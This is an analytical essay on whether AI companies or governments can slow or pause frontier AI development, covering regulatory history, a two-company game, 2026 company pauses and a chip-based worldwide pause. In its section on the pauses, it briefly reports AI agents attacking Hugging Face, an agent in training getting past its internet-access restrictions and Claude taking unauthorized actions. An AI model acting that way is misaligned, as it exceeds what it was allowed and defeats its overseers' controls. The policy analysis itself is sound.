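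People who want a project to go ahead also have an incentive to misstate its cost. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and bridges, is said to have routinely understated costs to win approval, then asked for more money once construction had begun. Cost overruns are common in public building projects, even though their engineers can innovate too. This suggests that whether costs are overestimated or underestimated depends partly on who gains from the error.

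Rules also change before they take effect. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules, which found that officials had changed every one during drafting in ways that saved money. A cost forecast that isn't updated after such changes will be too high for the final rule, even if it was accurate for the original. The same is true when regulators grant exemptions later. The EPA predicted that banning dinoseb, a pesticide, would cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then let some of them use paraquat, which was cheaper but also harmed the environment.

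Forecasts can be too low because they leave out some costs. The EPA omitted items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps from its estimates for several rules on hazardous waste, and later calculated that exempting those items would save $200 million. Official forecasts also rarely include managers' time, disrupted production or investments that companies decide not to make. In some models of the whole economy, the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 per cent higher than direct spending on compliance, but nobody has tested these models against real outcomes. The studies of past rules mostly leave out the same costs, so we cannot use them to judge whether the omissions matter.

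Finally, people remember the most dramatic mistakes. The Cry Wolf Project collects industry warnings that did not come true. Correct warnings are less likely to become case studies, because a regulator who believed one may have abandoned the rule, leaving no actual cost to measure.

Some of these claims can be checked against later evidence. OSHA considered a cotton dust limit half as high as the one it adopted for yarn-making, but rejected it as technically infeasible for most plants. Researchers who returned to the industry several years later found no new technology that would have made the stricter limit widely achievable. OSHA also chose a limit of 1 ppm for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, although government scientists wanted 0.1 ppm. In 1984 no instrument could reliably measure levels much below 1 ppm, but better instruments existed by 1987.

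### What this suggests about AI rules

When an AI company says it cannot meet a rule, the record supports taking its account of present methods more seriously than its predictions about the industry's future. In 1974, engineers at a PVC plant knew what their equipment could do, but neither they nor the regulator knew what competitors would invent in 1975. Predictions that a whole industry will close deserve particular scepticism, since they did not come true in five of the six disputes the Office of Technology Assessment studied.

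These cases are too few to give a probability that an AI company is wrong when it says a rule cannot be met, and some of their lessons apply only to certain kinds of rule. Engineering cannot make a risk score satisfy fairness measures that have been proven to conflict. The vinyl chloride rule set a limit that inspectors could measure and let companies choose how to meet it. A rule that a watermark must survive common kinds of editing is similar, because anyone can edit a thousand images and count how many marks remain. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure whether a model is "safe", so companies may satisfy them without achieving the purpose of the rule, much as smelters gave workers respirators and left the lead in the air.

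The costs of AI rules also differ from those in studies of past rules, which mainly count equipment and running expenses, where a cheaper method can make a large difference. Under the testing law discussed earlier, nearly all of the cost came from the late launch, so cheaper testing alone would save very little. For a frontier developer, losing a lead may matter more than any equipment cost, and the studies provide little evidence about such losses. They provide even less about halting development altogether. Past moratoria on other technologies are a closer comparison for that.

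AI companies may find new methods faster than chemical companies did, because changing software is usually quicker than rebuilding a plant. But their products also change quickly, so a method that works on this year's model may fail on the next. The record gives no reason to assume that faster discovery will outweigh this problem.

The power press case is relevant to proposals for independent testing of AI models. An organisation that certifies a model could be sued if the model later causes harm, and might decide that the fees are not worth the risk. Before calling a testing requirement feasible, a legislature should find out who is willing to do the testing, what they would charge, and who would be liable for mistakes.

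When an industry says it cannot meet a rule, regulators can still set a demanding target with a fallback, as OSHA did by allowing respirators, or set a deadline and review it, as California did. Companies may invest less, though, if they expect the regulator to relax the requirement at the review. One safeguard is to grant more time only to companies that can show what they have tried. When OSHA set its vinyl chloride limit, it could not tell how far plants could reduce exposure, partly because none had installed all the available controls.

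## Whether one AI company can slow down alone

A company that had to cut vinyl chloride could expect its competitors to face the same rule. An AI company that slows down by choice can't be sure its rivals will do the same, so people often say that no company can slow down while its rivals continue.

Some company statements can be mistaken for the claim that one company cannot slow down alone. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*, Anthropic holds that one company cannot manage the risks of AI alone. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both statements could be true even if either company could easily slow its own work. The claim that a company cannot slow down alone needs a further condition, usually that the company must remain among the leading developers.

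Amodei (2026) states that condition openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, which he calls "pacing" and distinguishes from halting training. He writes that if companies coordinate, they can get this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The cost assumption is that companies must keep that advantage, and there are serious arguments for protecting it.

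### The case for keeping up

80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity, points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. These losses can compound, because a company with less income can buy fewer chips, which makes it harder to attract researchers.

Pausing may also set a company back further in the future than it would now. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if a competitor's AI systems could do all the work of AI research, 80,000 Hours expects those systems might make several months' progress in that month.

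A company that falls behind may also lose influence over the others. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices put pressure on its rivals to match them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits it also works to some extent for others. The blogger thezvi takes that admission as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to lead, since leading also speeds up the whole field.

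The most important argument against slowing down alone is that it might not make anyone safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if another company does. On those figures, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out.

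However, the same figures can favour a delay. If Anthropic and one rival are equally likely to get there first, the overall chance of success is 70 per cent. A short delay that cut Anthropic's chance of being first to 45 per cent would still improve the overall odds if Anthropic used the time to raise its own chance of success from 80 per cent to more than about 82 per cent. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on how much safety the company gains from it, even if rivals partly fill the gap.

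The argument also relies on the company's opinion that it is more careful than its competitors, which cannot be true of every company. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that each developer might believe this about itself and conclude that it should keep going.

Arguments for keeping up with rivals tend to leave out the drawbacks of racing, such as losing staff. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought both companies were racing irresponsibly. Restraint can also attract customers. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. These two cases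 don't show that restraint benefits a company overall.

### A game with two companies

A simple game shows the difference between what a company can do and what it gains by doing it. Two companies each choose to continue at full speed or slow down. The invented scores show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its safety.

| | Rival continues | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
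| **Company continues** | 2 each | Company 4, rival 0 |
| **Company slows** | Company 0, rival 4 | 3 each |

If the rival continues, the company gets 2 by continuing and 0 by slowing. If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. Continuing is therefore better for the company whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

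In the game, a company can slow down alone, but it then gets 0, which is 2 less than it would get by continuing. Someone who says the company "can't" slow down has assumed that it must not give up those 2 points.

A government could change the choice by imposing a penalty, *p*, on any company that continues. Slowing is then better in both cases if

0 > 2 − *p*, so *p* > 2 (when the rival continues)

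3 > 4 − *p*, so *p* > 1 (when the rival slows)

A penalty above 2 therefore makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then slow, so neither incurs the penalty and each gets 3. With a penalty between 1 and 2, a company does better by matching its rival, so both will slow if they trust each other and continue if they don't.

Companies might also cooperate without a penalty if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose both slow until one of them continues, after which both continue forever. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a company values the next round compared with the present one. Slowing every time is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while continuing now is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Slowing is at least as good if *d* is at least ½.

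This solution requires each company to see what the other is doing, and training runs are easy to hide. It also requires the companies to compete again after this round. If a company expects the winner of this round to gain a permanent lead, promises about later rounds will not restrain it.

### What a company can do and what an industry can do

In *Feasibility*, Stemplowska (2016) borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between how difficult an action is and how much it costs the person who does it. Cycling from Oxford to Heathrow with a passenger is difficult, but she would not mind doing it for someone she liked. Kissing a frog is easy, but it would disgust her. She thinks feasibility depends on difficulty. By this standard, one company can feasibly slow down, since postponing a training run is easy even if the company hates the consequences.

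A long slowdown may be feasible for an AI company but infeasible for its chief executive, if the directors would replace anyone who slowed the company down for long.

Collective action must meet a further condition to be feasible. Stemplowska imagines everyone in the world who can touch their nose doing so next Tuesday. Each would succeed if they tried, so the conditional test implies that the action is feasible. She thinks it plainly isn't, because billions of people have no way to decide on it together or to find out that anyone needs them to do it. On her account, a group can feasibly do something only if some set of incentives would probably get every member to do their part, and if the members can know what that part is without learning it from the offer.

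She illustrates this with two people in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons. They can save a life by pressing the same number, but they cannot communicate. If they choose at random, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the life, and she thinks doing so is not feasible for them.

AI companies are in a much better position because only a few are at the frontier, their leaders can talk to each other, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that they have signed a joint letter about pacing. They still have to agree on how much to slow down and how to check on each other, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. But if they can work out those details, then on Stemplowska's account their reluctance alone does not make a joint slowdown infeasible.

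The ability to communicate also affects whether a company can use its rivals as an excuse. Stemplowska discusses David Estlund's example of two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient needs both surgery and stitches. If Slice operates and Patch does not stitch the wound, the patient will die in agony. Both go golfing. Stemplowska argues that neither does wrong by staying away if they cannot communicate and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. But if Slice had a way to bring Patch to the operating table, he would be wrong to go golfing. A company whose leaders can telephone their rivals is more like Slice in this second case.

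### Who says it cannot be done

Cohen also argued that a justification can fail because of who offers it. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992), he discussed the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would produce more at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. An economist who says this is making a prediction. But if the high earners say it to the poor, the poor can ask why the high earners would produce less at the old rate, since that is largely their own choice.

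Cohen compares this with a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he will not return their child unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. Everything he says may be true, and the parents may be wise to pay. But the kidnapper cannot use the argument to justify himself, because he is the one keeping the child from them.

"It cannot be done" likewise sounds different when the speaker's own choice makes it true. A company that says it cannot slow down because its rivals won't is only partly in the kidnapper's position, since it does not control its rivals. But if two companies each give the other as the reason they can't slow down, they are together creating the race they cite. In the same Atlas Daily report, the AI researcher Max Tegmark argues that companies stalled regulation for years and so helped create the race that they now say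 prevents them from slowing down.

A company can answer Cohen's challenge by helping to change the situation, for example by supporting a law that would penalise every developer for racing, itself included. It is then no longer just using its rivals' behaviour as an excuse. Amodei does call for such a law, although a company gives up much less by supporting legislation in an essay than by slowing down.

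### What the companies promised

OpenAI's safety policy deals explicitly with rivals. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company says it could adjust its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released, or built, a high-risk system without comparable ones. It may do this only if it meets three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
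- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's reason for this clause is that its own safeguards can do less to reduce risk when a rival raises the general level of risk, not that safeguards are infeasible. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless developer could also lead all of them to lower their safeguards to just above that developer's.

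Anthropic changed its policy in a similar direction. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), one of Anthropic's reasons is that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible to achieve without collective action across the industry.

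That may well be true. A single company might be unable to protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, for example. But a company that cannot make its next model safe enough can still decide not to build it. Building the model, meeting the safety standard and acting alone form a conflict set, meaning that a company cannot do all three. Anthropic's old policy required it to give up building the model, while under the new one it may relax the safety standard if it has no significant lead.

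In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a conditional slowdown. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. In the two-company game, a company that makes this promise never gets 0. If both companies make it and can check on each other, they can both slow down and get 3. If either refuses, the promise doesn't change the outcome.

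### What the companies paused

Despite these reservations, both companies have held back work without waiting for their rivals. The table lists pauses in 2026.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Some training; new product features | Until each reassigned team met security criteria | Other development |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models close to release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August | Work that met a tougher security standard |
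| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | No end date | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research; existing products |

During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, Axios reports.

In August, OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and it discovered that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a tougher standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the affected projects would wait as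 long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI also said that its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If this applied to all of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would use a sixth of the total, or two months' worth every year. A permanent safeguard can therefore take more computing away from other work than a short pause would.

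On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. 80,000 Hours says that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

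OpenAI stopped work again later that month, after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

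On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would recover some of the lost time, but by no means all.

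Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research and development continue, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The two judgements are about different things, since Amodei was describing a loss in a commercial race and Anthropic mainly wanted better security. But if the smaller-scale research recovers most of the lost time, Anthropic also loses less than six weeks of its lead.

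Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects more from this rule. He estimates that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

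Outsiders cannot easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Anthropic's share prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could provide better evidence. Anthropic has committed to having them, but thezvi says developers have not given such evaluators the full access that was promised.

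### From six weeks to a year

Short pauses show that a company can slow down while its rivals continue, but not that it could bear the cost of a long pause.

Some earlier delays were longer than six weeks. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. Tech Trenches reports that the company also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But withholding a finished model from customers is different from stopping research, because the company can work on the next model in the meantime.

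Recent conditions were also unusually favourable. OpenAI had slowed some of its own work that autumn, so Anthropic was not slowing down while its rival worked at full speed. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares. Its share price rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. A company that was short of money, or whose investors expected the delay to last a year, might fare much worse.

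A long pause would also use up the company's lead. Suppose a company is three months ahead and stops all research. Its rivals would catch up in three months at their present speed, or in about three weeks if AI systems made their research four times as fast. The company could pause for longer, but it would then be behind.

The few months that usually separate the leading American companies may not be enough time for the safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary to make it very small. A lone company could hold back its own models for a year or two, but it could not make its rivals do the same.

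Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A company acting alone could at least make its own decisions more predictable. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, so he evidently thinks it could stop. But thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it could not build AI safely. The promise would be easier to rely on if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop and let someone else judge whether that evidence had appeared.

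## Whether frontier AI development can be paused worldwide

A worldwide pause would require every company to stop, so none would have to worry that its rivals were carrying on. But companies can't impose such a pause on each other. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, would have to agree to it and enforce it.

Most people who call a worldwide pause infeasible take today's politics as fixed. The two governments distrust each other, and neither wants to risk falling behind. Most people who call a pause feasible assume the politics could change, and take as fixed the physical facts about how companies make AI chips and train models on them. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who helped write a recent proposal for a pause, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the proposal covers only the case where both countries want to pause if each can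 be confident that the other is pausing too. So it may be true both that the two governments won't agree to a pause and that they could enforce one if they did.

### Amodei's three reasons

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI, AI has great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely.

The second and third reasons are about whether a pause is worthwhile, not how hard it would be to carry out. If AI would help to cure diseases, a pause would delay the cures. If developers can build AI safely, a pause would prevent less harm.

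The first reason is also about a cost, since "must not" expresses what Amodei is unwilling to accept. But it relies on the factual claim that authoritarian states would keep building if democracies stopped. If that is true and nobody could change it, no pause would be worldwide, but Amodei offers no evidence for it in that sentence. In a worldwide pause, no state would build more advanced AI first, so this reason would not apply.

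In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had argued for infeasibility more directly, calling the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He wrote that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop when the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. He did think democracies could slow down slightly by denying their rivals chips and using the resulting lead to build more carefully.

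By September, Amodei was saying that companies *must* slow down. The third step of his plan was for democratic governments to try to coordinate as far as possible with authoritarian ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he called the higher forms of global agreement "unlikely", which is a weaker claim than "infeasible".

The September essay also explains why he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Safety researchers could learn little from the weak models of that time, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers could now use the extra time very well. His view of what a slowdown is worth has changed a lot in three years, which is normal for a judgement about costs and benefits. The change doesn't show that anyone has become more or less able to pause.

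In November Amodei added that "we would stop" if he ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. "We" presumably means Anthropic, while "infeasible" describes the whole field. The two statements are consistent, because a company controls its own training runs and not China's. But the promise fits poorly with his first reason. If nobody could build advanced AI safely, an authoritarian state that built it first would also endanger itself, and Anthropic's stopping would not remove the danger. Amodei would then have a much stronger reason to seek a worldwide pause.

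As he presents it, the claim depends largely on which costs are acceptable, and its main assumption is that democracies must keep their lead. How much of that lead a slowdown would use up is partly a question of fact. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, for example by training on the output of American models. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, even without an agreement.

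That conclusion concerns limits on computing power and delayed releases. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese ones did not, China would eventually move ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the race mathematically, finds that even rules that partially slow only the leading country can raise the world's risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing, although they can make the leading country less likely to cause one.

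### The case that a pause would fail

Other sceptics argue more clearly that a pause is impossible, for example because people would cheat. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, yet *5G CATS* (2026) reports that Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, who is accused of helping to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore using false paperwork. Investigators pieced such cases together from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

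Another reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a group of chips too small to matter today might be large enough in five years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, simpler factories would be enough, and these could feasibly be hidden. *Is a pause enforceable new paper out*, a forum post announcing that research, suggests that every policy of this kind may stop working once training runs become too small to police.

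Sceptics also doubt that rivals could trust each other enough to pause. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that knowledge cannot be uninvented once it has spread, and questions whether anyone can verify how capable a frontier model is. Even a sincere offer to pause can look like a trick. When Anthropic proposed a conditional pause in June 2026, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted how close in time the proposal was to the company's filing to go public.

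### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. They include Holliday, the statistician William Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen, who summarise it in Mint. They conclude that a worldwide pause is feasible and could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient.

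The plan relies on the difference between training a model and *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer questions. It has four parts:

1. Governments find and register the existing chips that can train frontier models, and check that nobody uses them for training.
2. Manufacturers stop making such chips.
3. They make *inference-only* chips instead, which can run approved models but are no practical use for training new ones.
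4. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones replace them.

People could therefore go on using existing models, and the world would have fewer training chips every year.

Governments could enforce a pause because very few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Fithian told Nautilus that a handful of governments could cut off the supply of new chips. China has probably come closest to making everything itself, he said, but still needs components from abroad.

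Existing chips are harder to control, but they are expensive enough that their sales usually appear in company and tax records. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, says that he and his co-authors think governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of them. Today's export controls cover sales and do not track where chips end up, so smuggling under those controls doesn't refute this estimate. It does show that the plan depends heavily on a good register of chips.

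The new chips are also less certain than the supply bottlenecks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimated that they would take one to four years. It warned that owners could probably convert some existing inference chips to training easily, so designers would have to make the new ones deliberately bad at training.

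The start-up Taalas has gone a long way in this direction for commercial reasons. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes its chip, which has a finished model permanently etched into it and can run no other. Taalas claims the chip is very fast, but the model is tiny by frontier standards. Chips like this have had limited commercial appeal because models soon go out of date, a problem that a pause would remove. But if an etched model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its owner might have to throw the chip away.

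A slightly older proposal relies less on new hardware. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by Aaron Scher, presents a version in which an international body would monitor compliance. Penalties for violators could include sanctions and even the destruction of infrastructure. The limits on research are meant to stop training from becoming so efficient that small groups of chips are enough. Their drawback, which the hardwired pause might avoid, is that governments would have to restrict what scientists may study and publish.

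### Whether inspectors could catch a violation

To verify a pause, inspectors need to know where the chips are and whether anyone is training on them. They do not need to measure what a model can do, which sceptics find hopeless. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be very hard to disguise as another use of the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among other work, although some ways of disguising the training weakened the method.

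AI can also be improved without large training runs. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors would also audit the jobs that use the most computing power, to check whether they are capabilities research, and could limit how long AI agents work without supervision. This would be more intrusive, and probably less reliable, because inspectors would have to judge what an experiment is for.

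Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development. Their failure would not necessarily make a pause impossible. Article VII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* requires owners to switch off their chips when inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are being used for banned training, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Checking that a data centre is off is far easier than working out what it is computing. Under this rule, poor verification makes a pause more expensive, because people lose the use of those chips. It would make a pause impossible only if inspectors could not find the chips at all.

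We would learn more from a realistic trial than from further argument. One team could try to hide a training run in a working data centre while another, with only the access a treaty would allow, tried to find it. Governments could also compare a trial register of chips with manufacturers' sales records. If a tenth of the chips sold were missing from the register, the estimate of 99.9 per cent would look much too optimistic.

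### How long a pause could last

Even if inspectors could enforce a pause at first, enforcement would become harder as training grew more efficient. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* borrows the idea of *breakout time* from the nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to build what the agreement forbids. A pause is at risk of failing once breakout time is shorter than the time other governments need to notice and respond.

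A simple formula shows how quickly this could happen:

*B* = *W* ÷ (*n* × 2^(*t*/*D*))

Here *B* is the breakout time in months, *n* is the number of hidden chips, and *W* is the amount of training the cheat needs, in chip-months (one chip running for one month). *t* is the number of years since the pause began, and *D* is the number of years it takes for training to become twice as efficient.

Astra needed roughly 100,000 chips for 5 months, or 500,000 chip-months. Suppose the forbidden model needs ten times as many, 5 million. Suppose also that the world has 20 million suitable chips and governments find 99.9 per cent of them, leaving 20,000 hidden. Breakout time would start at 5,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 250 months, or about 21 years.

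| Training becomes twice as efficient every | Breakout time after 5 years | Breakout time after 10 years | Breakout time falls to six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 7.8 months | About a week | 5.4 years |
| 2 years | 44 months | 7.8 months | 10.8 years |
| 3 years | 79 months | 25 months | 16.1 years |

If governments need six months to respond, a ten-year pause is realistic in the second and third rows but not in the first. The rate of improvement matters more than the number of hidden chips. In the first row, finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips would add only 3.3 years to the pause, while slowing the improvement from every year to every two years would double its length.

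The formula leaves out a lot. Hidden chips wear out, and a cheater would also need electricity and skilled staff. But a cheater could start early and adopt better methods over time, as long as nobody noticed for years.

How long a pause can last depends heavily on whether manufacturers stop making training chips. If the hidden supply also doubled every year, the pause in the first row would last only 2.7 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which computing power keeps growing during the pause. The longer such a pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumes development needs to reach the frozen frontier, and the agreement holds only while the other country still has time to respond.

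Nobody knows how fast training would become more efficient during a pause. Past improvements came while researchers had more and more chips for their experiments, and progress might slow sharply if they lost access to those chips. Researchers could investigate this now by working out how much computing power it took to discover the important improvements of recent years. If most of them needed large experiments, a long pause would look much more practical. If a few people with ordinary computers could have found them, even a well-enforced ban on chips might fail within a few years.

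Whether a pause is feasible also depends on when it begins, because existing AI already helps researchers build its successors. The post on breakout time argues that the more capable AI is when the pause begins, the less time someone who breaks the pause needs to reach dangerous capabilities. A pause that is feasible this year may therefore not be feasible in three years, even if governments are more willing by then.

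### Whether governments would agree

So far, neither government has agreed to slow AI down. In June, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, calls a pause "structurally unlikely" (*Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*). Even Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

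Public opinion in the United States gives politicians some room to act. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Krueger goes further and says that most Americans would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. But people who want slower progress may not want a ten-year halt, and American polls are not evidence of what China's leaders would accept.

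Past restraints on technology have had mixed results.

| Restraint | Inspection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments on recombinant DNA, 1974 | None; voluntary | Scientists waited until they had agreed on safety rules in 1975 |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | None on site | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 treaty | None | The Soviet Union secretly built a very large programme |
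| American and Soviet medium-range missiles, 1987 treaty | On site | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating |
| US funding for some risky virus research, 2014 | Through government grants | The government lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a new review process |

The two scientific pauses worked, but they were short and researchers expected to resume. The arms agreements are a closer comparison to an AI pause because rivals had to comply with them. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale when nobody could inspect its laboratories, while the missile treaty, which let inspectors onto military sites, lasted for three decades. Inspection therefore seems to help, though missiles are easier to count than experiments. None of these technologies was worth nearly as much commercially as AI,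 so the table gives little reason to be confident of a ten-year pause.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* bases its argument against an AI treaty on the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when that treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired the bomb since. But three of those four, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined. Four in more than 50 years is also far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Free Beacon credits American military protection for much of the restraint, and it may be right. That would suggest that states will give up a dangerous technology in return for enough security, which is a reason to ask what China and the United States would want in exchange for a pause.

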